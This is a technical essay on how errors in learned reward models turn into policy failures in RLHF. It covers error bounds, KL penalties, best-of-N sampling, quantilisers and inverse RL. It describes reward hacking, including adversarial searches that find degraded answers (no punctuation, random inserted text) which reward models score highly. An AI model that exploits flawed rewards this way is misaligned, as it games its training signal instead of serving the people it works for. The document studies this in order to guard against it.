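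The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on a learned reward and measured the results with a second, larger reward model. The learned reward agreed with this evaluator on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest improvement according to the evaluator, averaged over five runs, and the KL divergence from the initial model at that point. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an older standard training method.

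| Method | Peak improvement | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, spread bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one response | 1.17 | 29 |
| Several reward models, minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

The gap between 1.43 and 0.79 supports the argument that worst-case reward is the wrong target, since both methods used the same information about the size of the error. The comparison with GRPO is less convincing because the simpler version of the regret method did worse than GRPO, so the advantage depends on the practical refinements as well as the formula. The evaluator is a learned model, and the researchers also used it to set the initial δ and to tune the method, so higher scores from it may not reflect an improvement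 that people would notice.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A developer can also limit the effect of the error by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The limit of M√(KL/2) that Wahi derives for the change in average error gives a rule for accepting a new policy π over the reference policy π₀:

J(π) − J(π₀) ≥ Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀) − M√(KL/2).

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is certainly better under the true reward. At a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, for example, this requires the learned reward to improve by more than 0.2M.

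Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, and the developer uses best-of-N sampling with N = 2, which returns B with probability 5/9, A with 3/9 and C with 1/9. The expected learned reward rises by 0.102. The KL divergence is 0.16 nats and M is 0.14, so the developer subtracts 0.040 from that rise. The true reward therefore rose by at least 0.062, and the actual rise was 0.100.

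The allowance grows quickly as the policy moves. At a KL divergence of 2 nats it reaches M, the most the average error can change at any divergence. For best-of-N sampling, Wahi cites an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the KL divergence. With that bound, the allowance is 0.56M for four samples, 0.96M for sixteen, and more than M for twenty or more. All the policies in the table above performed best at 27 nats or more, so a KL limit strict enough to make this inequality informative would have ruled them out.

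### How a KL penalty transmits the error

Instead of setting a limit, developers often subtract a penalty and maximise Ĵ(π) − λ × KL, where a smaller λ lets the policy move further. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each response under the reference policy by exp(r̂/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π̂(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y)/λ) / Ẑ.

Training on the true reward would give a policy π* of the same form, with r* in place of r̂ and a different scaling constant Z*. Dividing one by the other gives

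π̂(y) / π*(y) = exp(e(y)/λ) × Z*/Ẑ.

The first factor lies between exp(−δ/λ) and exp(δ/λ). So does the second, because Ẑ/Z* is the average of exp(e/λ) under π*. A uniform error of δ therefore changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(2δ/λ). Constant offsets in the error cancel, so exp(M/λ) is also an upper bound. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives a bound of the same form on how far training can move a probability from its value under the reference policy, with the size of the reward in place of the size of the error.

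The next table shows the effect on the three answers when the reference policy gives each equally often and δ is 0.08.

| Penalty λ | Largest possible factor | Probability of B, true reward | Probability of B, learned reward | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 37% | 39% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 4.95 | 38% | 71% | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 2,981 | 8% | 99% | 0.046 |

The factor grows exponentially as λ falls, but the loss here only approaches 0.05, the regret from always giving B. A λ of 0.07 would give B a probability of 0.78, almost the same as under the policy that minimises worst-case regret. That match depends on the reference policy giving A and B equally often, because the KL penalty favours whichever answer the reference policy gives more often, even if both have the same learned reward.

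The three-part proof for a single choice also works for the penalised objective. The penalty is the same under either reward, so the two objectives differ by at most δ for every policy, and training on the learned reward loses at most 2δ of the true objective. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gives a tighter bound for strong penalties, 1/λ times an average squared error, which is at most δ²/λ when the error is uniformly bounded by δ. With δ = 0.08 and λ = 0.1, this bound is 0.064, compared with the 2δ bound of 0.16, and the actual loss for the three answers is 0.023.

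These limits include the penalty, and the loss in true reward alone can be much larger than 2δ. Suppose a good answer is worth 0.5, a bad one is worth 0, and the reference policy gives the good answer about once in 1.3 billion attempts. With λ = 0.02, training on the true reward raises the probability of the good answer to 98%. If the learned reward is 0.08 too low for the good answer and 0.08 too high for the bad one, training on the learned reward raises that probability to only 2%. The expected true reward is then 0.48 lower than after training on the true reward, a loss of three times 2δ. The penalised objective falls by much less because the second policy stays close to the reference policy and so incurs a much smaller penalty.

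Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for this loss in true reward, without assuming a uniform bound. The error enters the formula through exp(e/λ), which is also the source of the factor exp(2δ/λ). They conclude that reducing the penalty makes a flawed reward much more damaging. For example, suppose the reference policy gives answer D, which has a true reward of 0.05 and a learned reward of 0.95, once in a million times and the other three answers about equally often. Training with λ = 0.1 raises D's probability to about 1 in 43,000, and training with λ = 0.02 raises it to 33%.

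The same researchers, who work at Apple, also prove that the loss is at most

(W/λ) × (standard deviation of r*) × (root mean squared error),

where both averages are under the reference policy. W can be as large as exp(2B/λ) if rewards lie between −B and B, or as large as one divided by the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. For the three equally likely answers, W is at most 3, and the formula limits the loss at λ = 0.1 to 0.44. The actual loss is 0.018. For a language model, the smallest probability is so tiny that the second limit on W is useless, and the first is useful only if λ isn't small compared with the range of rewards.

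These results all describe the exact solution, which training may not reach. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers, the theoretical maximum gain in learned reward was 2.76. Best-of-N sampling gained 2.72, while the best GRPO and PPO runs gained 2.12 and 2.08. A trained model's probabilities can therefore differ from the formula for reasons unrelated to the reward error.

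Their last theorem is about averaging several reward models. If n models have independent errors that average to zero for every response, the expected loss from training on the models' mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Training on the mean of a hundred models would then give about a tenth of the expected loss of training on one. The theorem doesn't cover systematic errors. If every model overrates B by 0.06, their average also overrates B by 0.06, and adding more such models doesn't help. The researchers leave these errors for future work.

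## Whether a uniform bound can be established for a learned reward

So far we have assumed that the developer knows δ. To establish a value for it, someone has to show that the learned reward is close to the true reward even on unlabeled sequences, and labels alone aren't enough to show that. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a sequence has no label. Its true reward could be 0 or 1, and the data fit both equally well. Whatever score the learned reward gives the sequence, the error is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. A uniform bound below 0.5 therefore requires either a label for every sequence or an assumption that connects the rewards of different sequences.

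### Labelling every input

For a small set of inputs, labelling everything is feasible. Suppose people rate each input between 0 and 1, and their ratings are independent and right on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, the mean ratings of all K inputs are within δ of the true rewards, with probability at least 1 − α, if each input gets

n ≥ ln(2K/α) / (2δ²) ratings.

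For 40 state-action pairs, δ = 0.08 and α = 0.05, this comes to 577 ratings per pair, or about 23,000 in total.

Nobody can rate all of the roughly 10^470 possible 100-token responses even once, and the formula requires about 85,000 ratings of each. The number per response is this low because n grows only with the logarithm of K.

Checking a random sample gives a much weaker guarantee. If a developer checks n randomly drawn answers and finds no error above 0.08, the share of answers with larger errors is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300,000 checks, that limit is 1 in 100,000. The one-in-a-million answer D, with its error of 0.90, would have a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample.

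### Rewards that change slowly

Suppose the true reward changes by at most L* per unit of distance between inputs, and the learned reward by at most L̂. If an input s is at distance h from a labelled input t, the triangle inequality gives

|r̂(s) − r*(s)| ≤ |r̂(t) − r*(t)| + (L̂ + L*) × h.

If the error on every labelled input is at most 0.02, both rates are 1, and every possible input is within 0.03 of a labelled one, then δ = 0.08 is a valid uniform bound.

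The number of labels needed for a uniform bound depends on the number of input dimensions. Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. A grid with 17 values per dimension can put every input within 0.03 of a grid point. Labeling every grid point takes 289 labels in two dimensions and about 2 trillion in ten.

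A developer can calculate an upper limit on L̂ from the parameters of the reward model, but has to assume one for L*. It is hard to find a distance between texts for which L* is small. For example, inserting "not" into medical advice can turn a good answer into a dangerous one. If one word can change the true reward by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives a bound of at least 1 for any text without a label, which is no tighter than the limit the scale already sets.

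Linear rewards allow a stronger conclusion. Let φ(s) be a list of features of the input, and suppose r*(s) = θ* · φ(s) and r̂(s) = θ̂ · φ(s), where θ* and θ̂ are lists of weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error on any input is at most the distance between θ̂ and θ* times the length of φ(s). If φ(s) never has length greater than 1 and θ̂ is within 0.08 of θ*, then δ is at most 0.08 on every input, however unlike the training data it is. This guarantee covers unseen inputs only because the true reward is assumed to be exactly linear in these features.

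### Rewards that are almost linear

True rewards are more likely to be roughly linear than exactly linear. Even if some linear function is within ε of the true reward on every input, a learner that sees only some of the labels may not find that function. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows how much accuracy the learner loses as a result.

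Their learner chooses a small set of inputs that together cover all directions in feature space, looks up the reward of each, and fits a weighted least-squares line. If the observed rewards are themselves wrong by at most β, the fitted reward satisfies the uniform bound

δ = ε + (ε + β) × √(2d).

The next table shows the bound for ε = 0.01 and error-free labels.

| Features d | Labels needed, at most | Uniform bound δ |
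|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 627 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 7,747 | 0.457 |
| 4,096 | 34,724 | 0.915 |

The number of labels doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so a modest amount of data is enough for a uniform bound. But although some linear function in every row is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere, with 4,096 features the learner can guarantee only an error of at most 0.915. Even if the true reward is exactly linear (ε = 0), labelling errors of up to β can grow to errors of β√(2d) in the learned reward.

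More labels don't necessarily help. Lattimore and colleagues consider a very large set of options whose feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. One option is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. These rewards are almost linear, because a linear function with the good option's features as its weights gives that option 1 and every other option at most ε in absolute value. But a learner that sees a reward of 0 for one option learns nothing about which of the others is good, so on average it has to try about half of them.

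For a suitable set of options with 1,000 features, any method that always finds an option within 2ε of the best needs at least 18 trillion labels in some cases. Fewer than 8,000 labels are enough to find one within 92ε. (Other sets of features are easier, and the researchers give a way of calculating the loss of accuracy for a particular set.)

This loss is specific to uniform accuracy. If the test and training inputs come from the same distribution, the average squared error falls towards a constant multiple of ε² that doesn't increase with the number of features as the amount of training data grows.

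### Neural networks

Most reward models are neural networks, which can represent far more than linear functions. In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) asked how many samples it takes to learn a function that is itself a neural network. This is a favourable case, since the learner is given the architecture, can choose each sample based on earlier ones, and receives exact function values.

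The networks take d numbers between 0 and 1 as input. They have L layers, each with up to 3d units, and no coefficient is larger than c in size. Each unit uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Any method that learns every such network to within 1/1024 on all inputs needs at least

2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2)) samples.

For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10^160, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The general form of the theorem still requires about 10^131 samples for an accuracy of 0.08, and these networks are much smaller than a language model.

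The proof uses functions that are zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. Wherever the learner samples, some region between the samples is empty, and a network of this size can have a spike there. Every sampled value is then zero, so the learner can't distinguish this function from one that is zero everywhere. The large error on answer D is a spike of this kind.

The number of samples is so large partly because the theorem allows extremely steep functions. If the true reward changed by at most 1 per unit of distance, the earlier grid would need 17^15, or about 3 × 10^18, labels for 15 inputs, which is far fewer than 10^131 but still too many to collect. Berner and colleagues use the same kind of argument for their upper limit. They show that bounded coefficients limit how fast a ReLU network can change, so interpolating between enough samples always works. For the example with 10^160 samples,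 their formula shows that about 10^243 are enough.

Average accuracy requires far fewer samples than uniform accuracy, and the number grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. To illustrate the difference, the researchers trained a network on 1,000 random samples of a wavy function of a single variable. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as much. They also ran 8,640 training experiments with one or three input variables, and the largest errors again clearly exceeded the average errors. In one case they examined closely, the large errors came from spikes in the target function that fell between the samples.

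Uniform learning is feasible for some other classes of functions. A polynomial in one variable with degree below m is determined by m exact samples. Similar results hold for polynomials with many variables but few terms, and for functions in certain reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which limit how irregular their functions can be. If a developer knew that the true reward belonged to such a class, the theorem about networks wouldn't apply, but human preferences over text don't obviously belong to any of these classes.

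The theorem also describes only the worst function in its class. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical networks are as hard to learn, and whether similar limits hold for transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Their result rules out a general guarantee based only on the architecture, the size of the coefficients and a realistic amount of data, but it doesn't prove that any particular reward model has a large δ.

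### Learning rewards from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer watches an expert and infers what reward the expert is maximising, instead of asking for ratings or comparisons. Many rewards usually explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's policy. They call the estimate accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. They measure the distance between two rewards as the largest difference over all states, actions and time steps, as in a uniform bound.

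The learner has a simulator that it can start in any state, and it knows the expert's policy. With S states, A actions, H time steps and a failure probability of α, some environments require on average at least

(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × (½ ln(1/α) + S/5) samples.

For 10 states, 4 actions, 100 steps, ε = 0.08 and α = 0.01, with rewards between −1 and 1, that is about 26 million samples. The researchers prove that sampling every state, action and time step equally often achieves the required accuracy, and their formula gives about 9 trillion samples for this example. The two formulas grow at the same rate up to logarithmic factors, but their constants differ greatly.

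The guarantee is that the estimated set contains a reward within 0.08 of the true one. It doesn't identify that reward, so it doesn't give a δ for any single reward. A developer who picked the zero reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1. Metelli and colleagues list the accuracy of a single selected reward among their open questions.

Adding assumptions to shrink the set can make matters worse. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the expert chooses an action that is slightly more likely than the alternative to lead to state X rather than state Y. This choice implies that X is worth at least as much as Y. But if a tiny error in the learner's estimated probabilities reverses which action seems more likely to lead to X, the learner concludes that Y is worth at least as much as X. If the true rewards are 1 for X and −1 for Y, the closest reward that fits this mistaken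 conclusion is wrong by 1, however small the error in the probabilities.

Without a simulator, the learner may almost never reach some states. Metelli and colleagues write that controlling the largest error is then "no longer a viable option". In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) cover that case. The number of recorded episodes they need grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and with how poorly the recorded behaviour covers the states that matter. They average the error over the states that a policy visits, so rarely visited states can still have large errors. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), other work on recorded data does not try to learn the exact set of compatible rewards, and instead estimates the tightest learnable sets inside and around it.

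### Mistakes about how people behave

Inferring rewards from behaviour also requires a model of how people act on their preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied what happens when that model is slightly wrong. The learner chooses the reward parameters that make the observed demonstrations most probable under its model of the human.

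The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any demonstrations and any model of the human, the true behaviour can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the model in every state and under every reward, yet the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value.

The construction changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver might be much more likely than the model predicts to turn the wheel by 12.3417 degrees, but no more likely to turn it by any noticeably different angle. This greatly changes the probability of the data while barely changing the overall distribution. Hong and colleagues consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

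They also prove a positive result. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least some rate c, both for the real human and for the model. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. The expected squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is then at most

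(2/c) × the average KL divergence of the model from the human,

where the average is over the states the human visits.

If c is 1 and the average divergence is 0.005 nats, the expected squared distance is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.1. The limit on the squared distance is proportional to the divergence, so halving the distance requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. For a linear reward whose feature vectors have length at most 1, a parameter distance of 0.1 would give δ = 0.1. But the limit applies to an average over possible sets of demonstrations, so a particular set can lead to a larger error.

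The curvature condition doesn't always hold, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments, small errors in the model of the human didn't cause large errors in the reward. These experiments used simulated biases in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, and demonstrations from real people. The proof also assumes that perfect knowledge of the human's behaviour would leave only one possible reward. Feedback from people who see only part of what happens may leave more than one, as the earlier example of hidden error messages showed.

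### How much information the bound requires

A simple counting argument gives a limit that applies to every method of learning. Suppose N inputs have unrelated true rewards, each anywhere between −1 and 1. A learned reward with a uniform bound of δ places each of them in an interval of length 2δ, and it takes at least 1/δ such intervals to cover the whole range. To single out one combination of intervals for all N inputs, the learner needs at least

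N × log₂(1/δ) bits.

At δ = 0.08, that is about 3.6 bits per input. A comparison between two answers has two possible results, so it supplies at most one bit. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses two preference datasets, the larger of which contains 75,077 comparisons. The labels in that dataset could determine at most about 20,600 unrelated rewards to within 0.08.

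Real rewards are related to one another, and a reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about human preferences from text. The argument therefore shows that nearly all the accuracy on unseen inputs has to come from this earlier learning or from assumptions about how rewards generalise, not that 75,077 comparisons are too few.

A learned reward might also lead to good decisions without being accurate everywhere. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a learned reward needs just to avoid catastrophe. In their model, an agent knows its environment and perfectly maximises a learned reward that depends only on outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V. This threshold is at most the value of the best policy someone could choose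 while knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward.

Their first theorem states that a learned reward that reaches the threshold must carry at least

(1/p) × KL(V ‖ u) bits

of information about the true reward. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and u. The number u is roughly the true reward an agent would get by maximising an unrelated reward function. (Precisely, it is the mean for the best such function plus half the standard deviation.) To find p, one takes the outcome that a capable agent could most reliably bring about and averages its chance of success over the possible environments.

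If V is 0.5, u is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the theorem requires about 2.3 billion bits. The factor 1/p is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the learned reward has to identify enough good outcomes to ensure that at least one is attainable.

The theorem also limits when a uniform bound is possible. If the best policy is worth at least V + 2δ, optimizing a learned reward with a uniform error bound of δ yields a policy that reaches the threshold V, so the learned reward must contain at least as much information as the theorem requires.

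Marklund and colleagues believe the amount of information required would be prohibitive for a real coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of outcomes to fall back on. This estimate seems too high. The amount in the theorem is the number of bits needed to point to some safe outcome, not to describe a particular one in full. It would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2^(8 trillion).

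The theorem also requires that the true reward be independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes be independent of each other and have the same distribution. Under the second condition, an agent that learns one outcome is bad can infer nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The formula is the same, except that p is the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome.

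They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if a group contained 1,000 outcomes and each were independently attainable with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one was attainable would be 63%, and the factor 1/p would fall from 1,000 to 1.6. How much information a safe reward needs depends heavily on whether similar outcomes are closer to being attainable together or independently, which the theorem does not establish.

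Their model also assumes a fixed reward and unlimited optimisation. They prove that even a learned reward that carries very little information can improve on the uninformed baseline if the agent optimises it only weakly. They suggest updating the reward as the agent acts.

### What testing can show

Testing can show that δ is large but not that it is small. If a tester finds an input with an error of 0.3, δ is at least 0.3. If the tester finds no such input, there may still be one among the untested inputs.

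Optimisation itself provides a test. Suppose training on the learned reward raises its average by P while the average true reward falls by D, with both on the same scale. The average error then rises by P + D. Under any policy, the average error lies between −δ and δ, so it can't rise by more than 2δ. Therefore

δ ≥ (P + D)/2.

The same argument shows that the error width M is at least P + D, where D is negative if the true reward rises. In the three-answer example, switching from always answering A to always answering B raises the learned reward by 0.09 and lowers the true reward by 0.05. A developer who observed this could conclude that δ is at least 0.07 and M is at least 0.14. The actual values are 0.08 and 0.14.

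To measure D, researchers need a stand-in for the true reward. In a 2022 experiment, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a stronger "gold" reward model. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. After the peak, the rise in the learned reward and the fall in the gold reward both add to the lower bound on δ.

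In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, GRPO had raised the learned reward by 2.80 when the separate evaluator's score reached its largest improvement, 1.27. If both scores use the same unit, P is 2.80 and D is −1.27, so δ is at least 0.77. The researchers set both scores to zero at the start of training, but that doesn't give them a common unit. If one unit of the learned reward were worth 0.45 units of the evaluator's score, the same figures would be consistent with no error. A change of unit can't explain the pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, because multiplying by a positive factor can't turn a rising score into a falling one.

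A deliberate search for bad answers with high scores can find errors that ordinary training misses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched three leading reward models this way, the largest with 340 billion parameters. In more than 80% of attempts, they found an answer that the reward model scored higher than an ordinary one, although judges considered it worse. Some of these answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

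In a separate experiment, they measured the size of the errors by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained a smaller reward model on its outputs, then compared several ways of finding failures on 128 prompts. A strict failure was an answer that, relative to ordinary answers, the smaller model scored above average and the large model scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

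| Search method | Test prompts where the learned reward preferred the worse answer | Test prompts with a strict failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search aimed at the reward model's errors | 100% | 100% |
| Training well past the best point | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Changing the style of the text | 0% | 0% |

On scores standardised in this way, the error on each strict failure exceeds 1.96. The average error on ordinary answers is zero, so the error width also exceeds 1.96, and δ is at least 0.98 standard deviations even with the best constant subtracted for each prompt. A developer who tried only synonyms and changes of style would have found no strict failures and might have concluded that the reward model was reliable, but a better search found one for every prompt.

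The lower bound is measured against the large model, which is also a learned reward. If that model were wrong by up to 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would establish only that δ is at least 0.68 relative to the true reward.

Pathmanathan and Huang also searched for reward model failures, which they define as reversed rankings. If a reward model reverses the ranking of two answers, its error width is at least the true difference between them. They report how often reversals occur but not how large the true differences are, so their results show that errors exist without quantifying δ.

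Both teams added the failures they found to the training data. Pathmanathan and Huang's retrained models handled padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings better, and were about as accurate as before on ordinary answers. After two rounds of retraining, Bukharin and colleagues could no longer find failures with their method, and language models could train on the new reward for three times as many steps before their answers got worse. Retraining helped, but it doesn't provide an upper bound on δ, because a different search might still find failures.

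## What can be guaranteed when the error is small only on average

Abram Demski objected in a comment on *Bounding Goodhart's Law* that uniform bounds are very unrealistic in many cases. He expected the error to be very large in a few situations, such as wireheading, where an agent completely corrupts the measurement of its reward. He thought it more realistic to assume that the average error is small under some distribution, such as one over the plans that people might think up.

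Other critics accept the 2δ theorem but argue that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. In a well-known story, a colonial government paid a bounty for dead snakes, and people began to breed snakes to collect it. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of success while people hunted wild ones, but it became useless once they bred their own.

If maximising a learned reward leads to a regret of R, the learned reward must be wrong by at least R/2 on either the best option or the chosen one. In the story, the bounty was very wrong about breeding, so no small δ applied to all the options. We can therefore use the theorem to identify which premise failed, but this doesn't help a developer who has measured only the average error.

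Suppose a reward model is exactly right on all but one of a million responses, and it gives that one a score of 10 when its true reward is 0. The other responses have true rewards between 0 and 1. The average error is only 0.00001, but a system that maximises the learned reward would choose the overrated response every time.

### When a low average error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low expected error on its training distribution, yet the best policy according to that model has high regret.

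Whether a training distribution is safe depends on two chosen thresholds, an allowed average error ε and an unacceptable regret L. The error is measured as a share of the range of true rewards, and the regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. A single reward model that violates this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if no realistic training process would produce that model.

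A distribution that gives every input a nonzero probability is safe if ε is small enough. An input with probability p contributes p times its absolute error to the average, so that error can't exceed ε/p. This gives a uniform bound of ε/p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability of any input. For a single choice, the regret is also at most ε/p_min, without the usual factor of two, because the errors on the best answer and the chosen answer both count towards the same average.

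For an agent that acts repeatedly, Fluri and colleagues prove that a distribution is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p_min × L.

For example, with γ = 0.99, L = 0.1 and 40 state-action pairs that appear equally often in the training data, ε must be below 0.0018 if the returns span 100 times the range of a single reward, the most that this discount factor allows. If the returns span only the range of a single reward, ε must be below 0.000018. The condition is at most a factor of √2 stricter than necessary.

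This guarantee is useless for language models. If there are 10^470 possible responses, the least likely one has a probability of at most 10^−470, and the guarantee would help only if the average error were smaller than that.

### When it isn't enough

For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if some policy with a regret of at least L visits only inputs whose total probability in the training data is below ε. A reward model could give all of those inputs the highest possible reward and be exactly right on all others. Its average error would be below ε, but the bad policy would look optimal. Clipping the model's scores to the range of true rewards wouldn't help, since they are already within it.

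When training has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, Fluri and colleagues show that the safe distributions are exactly those that satisfy a certain set of linear inequalities. We can work these out for the three answers from earlier, with true rewards of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C in the training data. A reward model can't rank C first if its average absolute error is smaller than all three of these numbers:

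- 0.50c, the cost of raising C to 0.70
- 0.45c + 0.05a, the cost of raising C to 0.65 and lowering A to match
- 0.50a + 0.45b, the cost of lowering A and B to 0.20.

If A, B and C are equally common in the data, any average error below 0.167 guarantees that C's learned reward stays below A's. If C makes up only 2% of the data and A and B make up 49% each, an average error of 0.01 is enough to give C the same learned reward as A. A developer normally can't use the inequalities to check a dataset, because calculating them requires the true rewards.

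More varied data can't always solve the problem. A chatbot could give a harmful answer in many styles, for example in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 1,000 such styles, at least one makes up no more than a thousandth of the training data, however the developer collects it. Fluri and colleagues prove that if there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them visit the same input, every training distribution is unsafe.

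### What a penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover every input and the average error is small enough, training with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy produces a policy with lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the penalised objective. But for any fixed average error and penalty, a bad policy can be rare enough in the data to make the distribution unsafe.

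A KL penalty shows why. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 1, a harmful answer is worth 0, and the reference policy gives the harmful answer once in a million times. For training to raise its probability to 99%, the harmful answer's learned reward must exceed that of the others by

λ × ln(99 × 1,000,000) ≈ 18.4λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the reward model has to overrate the harmful answer by 2.84, which adds 0.0000028 to the average error. Making the penalty ten times stronger raises that number only to 0.000019. If the answer is rarer, the required overestimate grows with the logarithm of its rarity, but its weight in the average falls in proportion, so the average error can be as small as one likes.

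Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for standard RLHF, where the reward model learns from comparisons between responses from the reference policy. The training distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a low enough probability to at least one bad response. They expect this condition to hold for real language models, which put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

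These negative results show that a bad reward model could exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues call these results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The distinction seems to matter in practice, since Bukharin and colleagues found severe failures far more often through targeted search than through ordinary training.

### Limiting how much more often a policy gives each answer

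A small average error does give a useful guarantee if the policy can't concentrate too heavily on rare answers. Let ē be the average absolute error under the reference policy π₀, and suppose a policy π makes no answer more than K times as likely as π₀ does. Then

E_π[|e|] = Σ π(y)|e(y)| ≤ K × Σ π₀(y)|e(y)| = Kē.

The same condition limits the loss from using the learned reward. Let π̂ be the chosen policy and π a rival that also makes no answer more than K times as likely. If π̂ has at least as high an expected learned reward as π, then

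J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ [π̂(y) − π(y)] × e(y) ≤ Kē.

The last step works because both probabilities lie between 0 and Kπ₀(y), so they differ by at most Kπ₀(y). Here Kē takes the place of the 2δ in the guarantee under a uniform bound. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it compares the chosen policy only with other policies under the same limit. If the best answer has a probability of one in a million under π₀ and K is 100, none of these policies can give that answer with a probability above one in 10,000.

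Best-of-N sampling satisfies the condition with K = N. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N times the answer's probability in a single draw. A developer therefore loses at most Nē on average compared with choosing from the same N draws by the true reward.

For the response that the reward model overrates by 10, this gives the following results.

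| Draws N | Limit on the expected error, Nē | Chance of returning the overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 63% |

The overrated response still does almost no harm with 1,000 draws, but with a million the bound is as large as the error itself, so it guarantees nothing.

### Quantilisers

Demski believed that quantilisers would do better than maximisers when the error is small only on average. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her proposal as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. One of her examples of how a maximiser can go wrong is an agent tasked with making money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

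A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's responses by learned reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Each response entirely within that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, a response on the boundary gets the remaining probability, and all others get probability 0. The condition therefore holds with K = 1/q. With q = 0.01, the overrated response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the expected error is 0.001.

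Taylor also proved that no policy with the same limit on K has a higher expected learned reward than a quantiliser. *When to use quantilization* explains that a policy collects the most learned reward by giving the highest-scoring answer all the probability the limit allows, then doing the same for the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantiliser. Different values of q therefore give the best available trade-offs between learned reward and protection against error.

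For example, suppose the learned rewards of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The learned reward then averages 0.990 under best-of-100 sampling and 0.995 under a quantiliser with q = 0.01. K is 100 for both, so they have the same upper bound on the expected error.

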